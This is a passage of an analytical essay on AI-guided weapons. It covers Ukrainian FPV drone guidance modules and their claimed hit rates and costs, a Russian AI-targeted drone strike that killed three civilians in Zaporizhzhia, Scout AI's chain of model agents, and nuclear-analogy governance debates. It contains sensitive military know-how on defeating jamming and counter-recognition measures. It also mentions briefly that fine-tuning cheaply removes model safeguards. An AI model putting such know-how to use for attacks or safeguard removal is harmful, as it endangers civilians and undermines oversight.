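Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes their AI guidance in detail in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Operators at the front told her that only about 10 to 15 percent of missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach 30 to 50 percent.

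One reason is that the drones are hard to fly. The pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, and signals can arrive two or three seconds late. A truck moving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

The other problems come from the radio link. Hills and buildings interrupt it, and Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses contact with the drone just before it reaches its target. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones too.

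A guidance module solves this by taking over before the drone reaches the jammer. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells one for about $50 to $100. It is a camera and a small circuit board with software, and it fits between the rails that normally hold the drone's front camera. The pilot flies to the area by hand, finds a truck on the video feed and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the software takes control. One algorithm tracks the truck's movement while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline.

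The VGI-9, which drone makers described to Bondar as one of the most widely used systems, has extra steps for dealing with jamming. The pilot enters a PIN before each mission, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting. During the flight, the screen shows the signal's strength relative to noise. If jamming starts, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. The drone can then finish the attack alone, even against a vehicle moving at up to 80 km/h. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards thinner armour.

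With both products, a person picks the target. A third company, ZIR System, sells a module that detects possible targets itself and locks on from about a kilometre away. Its model can recognise infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. The list of categories doesn't show whether civilian vehicles are included so that the drone can avoid them or so that it can attack them.

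Fitting these modules to a new machine takes more work than swapping software on the Air Force's jets. ZIR supplies presets for common quadcopters, but adapting its kit to a new drone can take several weeks to a month because each design needs manual adjustments.

Bondar's central claim is that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. She reports that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. Their agreement is some evidence, since soldiers who depend on the drones have little reason to overstate how well they work. But the figures come from interviews, not from a trial or a log of strikes, and some interviewees make or sell such systems.

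The comparison also depends on what counts as an attempt. The lower figure may cover every drone that took off, including those that crashed on the way or never found a target. If the higher figure covers only drones that got close enough to lock on, the comparison attributes to the module work the pilot had already done. Units might also give modules to their better crews. A success here means a strike within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a drone may reach a tank without destroying it.

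The study's summary of its own numbers is not quite consistent. It describes the improvement as three to four times, but a rise from 10 to 80 percent would be eightfold, and only the smallest rise the ranges allow, from 20 to 70 percent, is less than fourfold. The study also reports that crews now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is almost the same claim restated, rather than separate confirmation, since a success rate of 12 percent means about eight drones per hit and 75 percent means between one and two.

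When Bondar wrote, few drones had this guidance. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it produced that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported her estimate that Ukraine's armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025. If that many were in use, counting launches and hits from units with and without modules would give far more reliable evidence than the interviews.

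### What one hit costs

The price of a successful strike depends on how many drones a crew loses along the way:

cost per hit = (drone price + module price) ÷ hit rate

Bondar's study gives no price for the drone, so the $500 figure is illustrative. The $100 module price is at the top of The Fourth Law's range, and the hit rates come from Bondar's interviewees.

| Who completes the attack | Hit rate | Price of drone and module | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
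|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, low estimate | 10% | $500 | 10 | $5,000 |
| Pilot, high estimate | 20% | $500 | 5 | $2,500 |
| Very skilled pilot | 50% | $500 | 2 | $1,000 |
| Module, low estimate | 70% | $600 | 1.4 | $857 |
| Module, high estimate | 80% | $600 | 1.25 | $750 |

The module saves a great deal for ordinary pilots but little for the best ones, so most of its value lies in giving average soldiers results that only experts used to get. Soldiers can also learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, whereas flying by hand takes many hours of practice.

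Modules would pay for themselves even if the true hit rate were well below the doubtful 70 to 80 percent. A $100 module on a $500 drone raises the price by a fifth, so it lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth. A crew that hits 15 percent of the time would break even at 18 percent. If the interviewees exaggerated and the true rate with a module is 30 percent, a hit would cost $2,000, still less than with an ordinary pilot.

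The formula leaves out the crew's time. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Bondar and Matt Mande, a typical strike by one FPV drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Counting their time would favour the module further, because a crew using it would fly fewer missions for each hit.

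A lower cost per hit also affects the added hazard. With $100,000, a unit could buy 200 drones without modules and score 30 hits at a 15 percent hit rate, or buy about 167 drones with modules and score about 117 hits at 70 percent. The same budget causes almost four times as many hits, though no single explosion is larger.

Accidental harm could rise or fall. In the first case, 170 drones miss and come down somewhere else, perhaps with the explosive still live, compared with only about 50 in the second. But a drone that has locked on behind a jammer will keep going if a family car pulls up beside the truck, and the pilot can't call it off. Hit rates don't measure how often either problem hurts a bystander.

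### The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia

In the modules described so far, software takes over after a person has chosen a target, but some Russian drones appear to choose their own. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, judged that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but no communication parts that would let an operator control the drones. Observers also saw V2Us choose targets independently and fly in groups, apparently keeping track of one another by painted markings.

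The V2U's explosive is conventional. The drone carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead, flies on a commercial Chinese electric motor and takes off from a catapult, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day while training their software.

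The best-documented case is from 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone called a Molniya flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes how the drone worked, citing Ukrainian officers, forensic investigators and drone experts. Before launch, people had programmed it to fly to that gas station. It navigated by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain. Close to the station, it was meant to pick its exact target, most likely a propane tank, which its software had been trained to recognise.

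The evidence for this is better than usual, but it has limits. The drones had no antennas, and the Ukrainians found small Nvidia computers called Jetson Orins on board. Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs. That establishes what hardware Russia used, but students and start-ups also buy this computer, and its presence doesn't prove that a drone chose anything. The data on the computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they could read the terrain images and target categories. The account of the software still relies on those officials, whose country is at war with Russia.

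Ukrainian officials have found the same computer in other Russian weapons. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that military intelligence identified one in a new cruise missile, the S-71M. Ukraine's Vector reconnaissance drones, supplied by the German company Quantum Systems, also carry Jetson Orins.

The people who planned the drone's flight chose a gas station in a city, which put civilians in danger however the drone found its way. The software only chose among objects at the station. The drone never reached the object it chose, and three people died because it failed to steer around a building. Some coverage of the strike overstated the software's role. *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026), published on the Polish site Spider's Web, presented the strike as the first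 time a machine, and not a person, had decided to kill civilians.

Bondar told the newspaper that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. Even this narrower claim seems to conflict with her April report, which mentions civilian casualties from the V2U. The strike is probably best described as the first with this much physical evidence.

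Whether the agent added hazard depends on what it replaced. A skilled pilot might have avoided the wall and hit the propane, which could have killed more people. A drone that flew to fixed coordinates would have hit whatever stood there. Compared with that kind of drone, software that looks for propane tanks makes a fuel explosion more likely. As with the chlorine tank imagined earlier, the harm could be far greater than the warhead alone would cause.

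Some people Kramer describes argue the opposite, that future weapons should be required to carry AI because a bomb or shell falls without any check on what is below. A drone that could recognise a crowd and turn away would be safer than a shell, but recognition made this drone better at finding propane.

Spider's Web reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic screens around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition, and have hung nets over more than 385 kilometres of road. The nets stop any drone that flies into them, but the screens work only when the software or a human pilot has to recognise a tank by its appearance, so they don't stop a drone flying to coordinates.

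Ukraine has also tested autonomous attacks on fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the attacks killed no civilians.

### Scout AI's chain of agents

The models on these drones are small and do one job, such as following a truck. Scout AI's system, Fury, controls vehicles with much larger, general models similar to those behind chatbots. The company has retrained these models for military planning and for interpreting camera images.

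In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a 2026 demonstration at a closed site in central California. After a person entered an order, a model with more than 100 billion parameters worked out a plan and divided it among smaller models of about 10 billion parameters, which ran on an off-road vehicle and the drones it carried. The vehicle drove to a chosen point and released the drones, which flew towards an unarmed truck. One drone hit the truck and detonated its explosive. Nobody intervened during the attack.

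The models acted as agents, with the large one instructing the smaller ones and those instructing the software that already steered the vehicle and kept the drones in the air. This makes Fury easy to add to machines from different manufacturers. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, Fury doesn't change the machines' low-level code, and Scout AI claims it can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine by reading the technical manual. The Air Force needed a common interface so that one company's software could control another's aircraft. If Scout AI's claim is true, Fury could do some of the translation between systems itself.

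A commander can give the order in ordinary language, such as telling Fury to find the red vehicle. Fury would then decide how to search and might send another drone ahead to look. Ordinary language is convenient but ambiguous. If two red vehicles are parked on the street, a soldier might radio back to ask which one. An agent might ask too, or it might settle on the first one it finds. If the large model made a mistake like that, it would affect every vehicle below it, and each smaller model could carry out its part of the wrong plan without error.

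The demonstration was a very limited test of safety. It showed that the chain of models could complete an attack on an unarmed truck at a closed site. One success gives almost no information about how often the system fails, and none about how it behaves when the enemy jams it or when civilians are in view. The company estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before use. Its chief technology officer, Collin Otis, said the system would follow defined rules of engagement, but how well it does so depends on how well the model recognises the situations those rules cover.

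Michael Horowitz holds that AI is not a weapon. Commenting on this kind of work, he argued that the United States has to adopt AI to stay competitive, but he also pointed out how hard it is to verify that such models behave reliably and securely. That difficulty is compatible with his view that AI is not a weapon, because a part that contains no explosive can still be the part that engineers understand least.

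### Which choices pass to the software

The arrangements differ most in how much of the operator's work they transfer:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the area | Who picks out the object | Who steers the final approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted FPV drone | Person | Person | Person |
| FPV drone with a guidance module | Person | Person | Software |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, as Ukrainian officials describe it | Person, before launch | Software | Software |
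| Scout AI test | Person, through the order | Software | Software |

The guidance module is the strongest case for the component view. It costs less than the drone, fits into a camera mount and doesn't change the explosive. A person has already seen and chosen the target. The module changes only how often the drone reaches it, as the likelihood claim predicts.

Even here, though, the module removes a safeguard, because the radio link was the pilot's only means of calling off an attack as well as the drone's main weakness. By the US military's control categories, a module would probably count as semi-autonomous while the link works and the pilot has time to intervene, and as autonomous once an enemy jammer cuts the link mid-flight. The Molniya had no link to cut. That helps its users, because pilots have become prime targets in this war and a drone without a pilot doesn't expose one.

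When software also picks the object, the component view has to explain that choice too. The Molniya flew towards propane tanks because of a list of categories and the training of its recognition model, which an investigator could not have learned from its wings, motor or warhead. Someone could have sent the same drone after trucks by loading a different list.

Bondar and Mande conclude from cases like these that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include any software that can select and attack targets, even if it runs on a server and only commands the drones. They argue that the decision to kill happens in that software, not in the drone. This comes close to the distinct-hazard view, but they don't present it as a reason to hold back, and they want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy at once. In their judgment, nobody has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal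 and manage everything else, although Russia's V2U has come closest. Elsewhere in the paper they describe Russia as already fielding "fully autonomous systems", so whether anyone has fielded one depends largely on how much a drone must do alone to count as fully autonomous.

Selling the software separately supports both views. It shows that the agent is a part with its own price and supplier, but a part fitted to many machines also brings its faults to all of them. Hivemind has flown on jets from three manufacturers and on the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that located a Russian air-defence battery for a rocket strike during a 2024 demonstration in Ukraine. Shield AI now plans to put Hivemind on Ukrainian attack drones, according to *AI-controlled weapons are here and scary* (Dahm, 2026). The versions surely differ, but they may share flaws.

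Testing the combinations is also a large job. Five companies are competing to supply mission software for the robot wingmen, and there are three prototype airframes, which already makes fifteen possible pairs. Each update to a program changes up to three of those pairs. A-GRA lets the Air Force swap programs in hours, but its engineers are supposed to analyze the safety of each function and each possible failure, which takes much longer.

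Keeping flight software separate from mission software makes part of that analysis easier. Engineers could test the flight software once for each aircraft and give it fixed limits on turns and on the permitted area. Those limits would apply no matter which mission program sent a command.

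## How do AI-controlled weapons compare with nuclear and conventional weapons in cost and difficulty?

A guidance module for a small drone costs $100 or less, while the United States plans to spend almost a trillion dollars on its nuclear forces over ten years. People draw opposite conclusions from gaps like this. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that rules modelled on nuclear weapons won't work for AI because it has no scarce ingredient that governments could restrict. In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), researchers started from much the same fact but called for a ban, because weapons that need no rare materials can spread to almost anyone.

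Both arguments depend on what we count as a weapon's cost. Developing the first one can cost a very different amount from building another or keeping one ready for decades.

### What a nuclear force costs

In *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034*, the Congressional Budget Office (2025), which prepares budget estimates for the US Congress, puts the total at $946 billion, or about $95 billion a year. Its previous ten-year estimate, from 2023, was $756 billion. The new total includes $129 billion for overruns, which the office calculated from the record of similar programmes. The other $817 billion is what the government's plans would cost if everything stayed on budget:

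- Ballistic missile submarines: $228 billion
- Laboratories, factories and their support: $193 billion
- Command, communications and early warning: $154 billion
- Land-based missiles: $140 billion
- Bombers, counting only a share for their nuclear role: $65 billion
- Shorter-range weapons and other nuclear activities: $36 billion

Warheads account for a small part of the modernisation bill. The Pentagon's submarines, missiles and aircraft account for $272 billion of the $309 billion for modernising delivery systems and the weapons they carry. The remaining $37 billion covers work on warheads and on a reactor for the new submarine. Another $72 billion would modernise the laboratories and the plants that make nuclear materials and components.

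A weapon can cost far more than the part that flies. In July 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the Sentinel, a new land-based missile, would cost $141 billion in 2020 dollars, 81 percent more than it had expected four years earlier. For 659 missiles, that comes to $214 million each. Most of the increase came from the silos, the launch control centres and the changeover from the old missile. The programme has to refurbish or replace 450 silos and all the cable that connects them. The $214 million excludes the cost of operating the missiles and some of the work on the new warhead, which falls under other programmes.

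The Congressional Budget Office also leaves out the cost of dismantling retired weapons, cleaning up old production sites and defending against other countries' missiles. But its figures are for one very large arsenal, and a state that wants only a few bombs can spend far less. North Korea has built nuclear weapons with a tiny economy. The American figures are better evidence of what it costs to keep a large force guarded, deliverable and under control than of what it costs to build a few bombs.

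### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons, which split more atoms. Nearly all nuclear bombs use highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are very hard to make.

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the kind that sustains this reaction in a bomb, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90 percent. The two main kinds of uranium atom are almost identical chemically, so engineers must separate them by their slight difference in weight, usually with long chains of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so engineers must produce it in reactors and then extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel in a reprocessing plant.

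Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that governments can draw a fairly clear line between civilian and military nuclear programmes, because a country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. Nuclear programmes are also hard to hide, because intelligence agencies can notice reactors, centrifuges and specialists moving across borders.

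Fissile material is the bottleneck for every nuclear bomb a state builds. A state that has built one needs more fissile material to build a second, however well its engineers understand the design. Stealing a design saves years of research but doesn't supply any plutonium.

Political choices, as well as cost and difficulty, have limited the number of states with nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the US defence secretary Robert McNamara thought that eight more states might acquire them by 1973. According to Asterisk, he also expected the cost to fall by a factor of two to five, which would let many others follow. Of his eight candidates, only China, India, Israel and South Africa built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later gave them up. Meanwhile, the United States and the Soviet Union had begun working together to limit their spread.

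### Fighters, cruise missiles and shells

Conventional weapons have no single bottleneck like fissile material, and their prices range widely. A modern crewed fighter costs roughly $100 million, a long-range cruise missile about $2 million and a large artillery shell a few thousand dollars. Contract prices vary a good deal by year and country, but the differences between these weapons are far larger.

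A fighter also needs a pilot. Training one for the most advanced aircraft takes years and costs roughly $10 million, and the pilot must keep flying to stay proficient. The aircraft needs mechanics, spare parts, fuel and a runway, but an air force can use it hundreds of times. A cruise missile flies once and needs no pilot, because older automation steers it to a target that people have already chosen. A shell is the simplest, needing only steel, explosive, a gun and a trained crew. In a long war, factory output is the main limit on the supply of shells.

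In *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Horowitz explains why some conventional technology stays exclusive even though it needs no rare ingredient. Stealth aircraft are expensive and complicated, and nobody sells them to the public, so armed forces have to pay for all the research themselves, which gave the United States a long lead. Precision guidance, by contrast, is about fifty years old and now benefits from commercial manufacturing, so almost any country can have some version of it.

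Horowitz gives the example of the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked American ships with drones that cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 each, and the US Navy fired $2 million missiles to stop them. If one missile is enough to stop a drone, the defender spends 40 to 100 times as much as the attacker. A cheap weapon can therefore impose a serious cost even when it never reaches its target, and that cost is hard to judge from the weapon's purchase price.

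### Three different costs of AI control

The cost of AI in weapons can mean the cost of training a frontier model, building and testing military autonomy, or copying finished software. These costs differ so much that an argument about one can be wrong about the other two.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Training one takes many thousands of advanced chips and a team of specialists, and a single run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to a January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and energy. That total is a poor estimate of one model's cost because the companies also use the chips to answer customers' requests.

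Most weapons with AI guidance don't need a frontier model. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Horowitz cites Ukraine as proof that an army can launch precision weapons without anything like ChatGPT. In a February 2026 paper, OpenAI separates general systems that plan and reason from narrow ones that recognise images or guide a weapon just before impact, but says the distinction is becoming less clear as general systems take over specialised work. Scout AI's chain of models is an early example of this change.

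The second cost is building and testing military autonomy, which is harder to price. Engineers must collect images of the right targets, adapt the software to each machine, and test it against jamming, bad weather and civilians in view. This takes years for the Air Force's robot wingmen, and just fitting ZIR's guidance kit to an unfamiliar drone can take up to a month. Engineers must repeat part of this work for each new machine and after each major update.

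Copying the finished program costs almost nothing. Even the low price of a Ukrainian guidance module covers hardware as well as software.

Running a copy costs money, and large models need much more computing than a tracking module does. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Patel, 2026), by the interview podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, estimates the cost of using AI for surveillance. Patel supposes that a model examines one image every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras. Each image takes 1,000 tokens, the units in which such models process data, and a million tokens cost 10 cents. Watching one camera for a year would then cost about $315, and watching all of them about $30 billion. Patel assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, which would bring the total down to $300 million after two years. One image every ten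 seconds would be useless for steering a drone, but the calculation shows that a copy needs computing power for as long as it runs and that the cost of this can fall quickly.

The average cost of control software depends on how many machines share it:

average cost per machine = development cost ÷ number of machines + cost of equipping one more

Suppose a program costs $500 million to develop and test (an invented figure), and each machine needs a $100 module. The average cost per machine is $500,100 for 1,000 machines and $600 for a million. The average cost of a Sentinel missile can't fall nearly as far. In the Pentagon's December 2023 estimate, research and development came to about $44 million per missile and procurement to about $91 million. Ordering twice as many would halve the first figure, but each additional missile would still cost close to the second.

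The best conventional comparison for control software may be the pilot it replaces. Training 1,000 fighter pilots at $10 million each costs $10 billion, and training another 1,000 costs about the same. If an equally capable program cost $5 billion to develop, it would pay for itself after replacing 500 pilots. Nobody has shown that such a program exists, and the calculation doesn't hold if the software flies well but misidentifies targets.

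### How the ranking changes

The table compares the three classes of weapons. The conventional prices and the cost of a training run are rough estimates. The module figures come from Kateryna Bondar's study of Ukrainian drones, and the Sentinel figures are in 2020 dollars.

| | Nuclear weapons | Conventional weapons | AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to develop | About $29 billion for research on the Sentinel alone ‒ Congressional Budget Office, 2025 | Tens of billions for a new fighter, far less for a shell | Hundreds of millions for a frontier model, far less for a small tracking model |
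| Cost of one more | About $91 million for a Sentinel, without its warhead ‒ Congressional Budget Office, 2025 | Fighter about $100 million, cruise missile about $2 million, shell a few thousand dollars | Almost nothing for a copy; $50 to $100 for a module to run it ‒ Bondar, 2025 |
| Scarce inputs | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced engines and electronics, factory capacity | Advanced chips for large models; none for small ones |
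| Skilled people | Nuclear engineers, missile and submarine crews, guards | Pilots with years of training; gun crews with much less | Researchers and test engineers; operators can learn in half an hour to a day ‒ Bondar, 2025 |
| Storage, delivery and upkeep | Guarded sites, silos and submarines; about $95 billion a year for the whole US force, including new weapons ‒ Congressional Budget Office, 2025 | Airfields and mechanics for fighters, depots for missiles and shells | Easy to store and send, but needs a platform, updates and new tests |
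| Harm per use | Tens of thousands of deaths or more in a city | From no casualties to the destruction of a large building | Depends on the platform and its surroundings |

One more Sentinel costs in the same range as one more fighter, and far more than a cruise missile or a shell. One more copy of a program costs the least. But developing a frontier model costs about as much as a major weapons programme, while a shell costs the least to develop.

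The order changes again when we compare cost per unit of damaged area. The next table uses the Sentinel's procurement price and assumes a 300-kiloton warhead. The other prices and explosive weights are round figures. The radius of blast damage increases with the cube root of the explosion's energy, so the damaged area increases with energy to the power of two-thirds. The last column therefore divides each price by the damaged area, where one unit is the area damaged by one kilogram of explosive.

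| Weapon | Price | Equivalent in TNT | Price per kilogram | Price per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel missile | $91 million | 300 million kg | $0.30 | About $200 |
| Small drone with module | $600 | 1 kg | $600 | $600 |
| Artillery shell | $3,000 | 10 kg | $300 | About $650 |
| Cruise missile | $2 million | 450 kg | About $4,400 | About $34,000 |

Nuclear weapons cost the most to own but are the cheapest way to destroy a large area, even though these figures ignore radiation and fire. The figures also omit the price of the warhead, which would narrow the gap. The cruise missile looks like a very poor purchase in this table because range and accuracy are left out. Horowitz recalls that in the Second World War a dozen bombers might each drop dozens of bombs to knock out one factory. A single guided missile can now hit a particular part of a building. For a commander who wants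 to hit one object, the price per hit matters more than the price per kilogram, and guidance modules save Ukrainian units money by lowering the price per hit.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

In a June 2025 essay, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI and nuclear technology differ in scope, in how easily governments can restrict access, and in how each adds to a state's power. Horowitz has overseen policy on emerging technology at the Pentagon, and Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown University. They wrote the essay after leaders of AI companies had called for an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

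Horowitz and Kahn describe AI as a general-purpose technology, with uses in nearly every part of the economy. Nuclear fission also has peaceful uses, but it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its most important political effect has come from weapons. Most military uses of AI are likely to be tasks such as decision support, and Horowitz and Kahn conclude that AI is "not a weapon at all". They take seriously the fear that AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction, but reply that having more physics PhDs would also make this easier for a country, and nobody regulates degrees as weapons.

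The comparison with PhDs is weaker than it looks, because a university needs years to train each physicist, while anyone with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of a model. The wider point about scope is sound for AI as a whole but may not hold for particular programs. Software that steers a drone towards propane tanks has a much narrower purpose than a chatbot. Governments also control explosives, even though they are useful in mining.

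The two writers call a resource "excludable", a term from economics, if its owners can keep it from others. Plutonium and enriched uranium are excludable, and the system for limiting nuclear weapons works like an export cartel, in which suppliers agree on who may buy. A cartel fails if customers can get the goods elsewhere. AI's closest counterpart to these nuclear materials is computing power, which a few companies dominate. Nvidia designs the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese firms have strong reasons to develop their own, and better algorithms can achieve more with the same hardware. AI companies also want their models to be widely used, which works against keeping them scarce.

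Horowitz and Kahn argue that acquiring a first nuclear weapon makes an enormous difference to a state's power, because even an old and crude one changes how other states treat its owner. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a sign of how much states care about that step. They see AI as more like aircraft carriers, machine guns or electricity, whose benefits depend on how good they are and how well people use them. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a possible exception because it might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

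The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also argues that AI development has no single threshold that brings overwhelming power, and that competitors will copy each advance. It notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, so even crossing a clear threshold first didn't give the country a permanent lead. A Lowy Institute commentary from January 2026 likewise quotes a sceptic who sees no clear end point to the race.

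This part of the case is persuasive about the standing of states, but a technology whose value rises by degrees can still become extremely dangerous. The machine gun, one of Horowitz and Kahn's examples of a technology without a threshold, killed vast numbers of people in the First World War.

### Patel's version

Patel reached a similar view by considering a dispute over who should control AI companies. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, after it refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The technology writer Ben Thompson argued that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of a widely read 2024 memo on superintelligence, had earlier compared private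 AI development to letting Uber improvise atomic bombs.

Patel rejects the comparison for two reasons. First, a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI resembles industrialisation, which changes every part of an economy. Thompson's logic would have let a government seize any factory during the industrial revolution because some factories could make weapons. Free societies instead restricted the dangerous products, and Patel would restrict destructive uses of AI in the same way. Second, several companies can build these systems, so a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can hire another.

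Patel says his view depends on his expectation that many companies will compete at each level of the industry. He agrees that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it should not be a private company.

His history of industrialisation includes nuclear weapons among the products that societies learned to live with by regulating specific uses, but it leaves out that governments also control the material that goes into those weapons. In a 2026 interview about Anthropic's nuclear comparisons, Derek Thompson summed up a middle position, in which the analogy is true only for the parts of the technology that resemble nuclear weapons. That would put a spreadsheet assistant and a system for planning attacks under different rules even if both ran on the same model.

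Patel argues against state control of AI companies, and Horowitz and Kahn argue against a global system for stopping the spread of AI. Neither essay measures the hazard that an agent adds to a weapon, so a reader could accept both and still think that a particular drone is more dangerous with an agent on board.

### Chips are a partial bottleneck

Klyman and Piliero agree that the nuclear comparison misleads in most respects, but they observe that training an advanced AI model, like making a bomb, requires a physical input that few actors have in quantity. According to the January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, several of which propose controlling the supply of advanced chips much as governments control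 fissile material.

Chips limit a different stage of production than plutonium does, though. Every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas a company needs a large cluster of chips only to train a model and can then copy the model without the cluster. Running a copy of a very large model still takes expensive chips, but a tracking program can run on a small circuit board. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia carried a computer that students and start-ups also buy. Controls on the most advanced chips could slow the training of a model that plans a military campaign, but they would barely affect software that follows a truck.

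How long the chip bottleneck matters also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Developers release open models for anyone to download and keep closed models on their own computers. In 2024, Klyman and Piliero wrote that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download. Patel predicted in March 2026 that within 12 months nearly anyone would be able to train a model as good as the best of that time. He also expected open models to match the closed models of early 2027 by late 2027 or in 2028. These are one commentator's forecasts, and the lag may differ between writing code, recognising images and planning a military operation.

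A one-year lag would still be valuable, because engineers could use it to find weaknesses and prepare defences before everyone had the same capability. But a lag only delays access, whereas a state without fissile material can remain without a bomb indefinitely. Horowitz and Kahn add that a slightly older open model may be good enough for most military work, which would give an army less reason to stockpile the chips that export controls cover.

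Governments can restrict closed models more directly. The Spectator reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend non-Americans' access to Fable and Mythos 5, its most advanced models, because of national security concerns. Such an order can work because users reach the models through the company's computers, but it would do little to restrict a model that people had already downloaded.

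Theft also threatens the control of AI more than it threatened the control of nuclear weapons. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the project despite extreme secrecy, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. A thief who copies a trained model's file has the finished product and needs only the computers to run it.

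### When low cost is a reason for concern

According to the 2015 open letter, which has more than 34,000 signatures, the main problem is that autonomous weapons need no scarce materials. The signatories expected these weapons, which they called "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", to become cheap enough for every major military power to mass-produce, and then to reach terrorists, warlords and dictators through the black market. Horowitz and Kahn would accept much of this premise, but they conclude that trying to stop the spread of AI is futile, while the signatories concluded that governments should ban offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control before an arms race began.

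The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because showing that a nuclear-style control would fail doesn't show how dangerous the technology is. Hatz makes a related point about the research she reviewed, that it is useful to learn when a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

Low cost makes a weapon more dangerous mainly because more people can use it. Klyman and Piliero note that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built only two, so no small group of states can decide who has the technology. Users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on examples they choose). CNAS (2026) warns that a more decentralised AI market would make access to powerful systems harder to control and safety practices harder to coordinate.

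Autonomous weapons need no plutonium, but they usually need explosives, which governments can still restrict. The signatories' forecast doesn't account for this. How easily people can acquire such weapons is also a separate question from how much harm large numbers of them could do.

### Why price doesn't measure added hazard

Added hazard is the difference in danger between the same machine under two controllers, and the price of either controller doesn't determine it. Two guidance modules might both cost $100, even though one has a recognition model that distinguishes ambulances from troop carriers and the other has a model that confuses them. Careful testing can also make a program more expensive but less dangerous.

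Nuclear budgets show the same thing on a much larger scale. Part of the $154 billion for command, communications and early warning pays for systems that detect an attack and rule out false alarms. Cutting those systems would save money but increase the risk of starting a war by mistake.

Difficulty is a poor measure of hazard for the same reason. A program that took one engineer a month to write could add very little hazard to a reconnaissance drone, while the same program could add an enormous amount to a missile-warning centre if officers there relied on it to decide whether an attack was real.

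## Can many cheap autonomous weapons do as much harm as a weapon of mass destruction?

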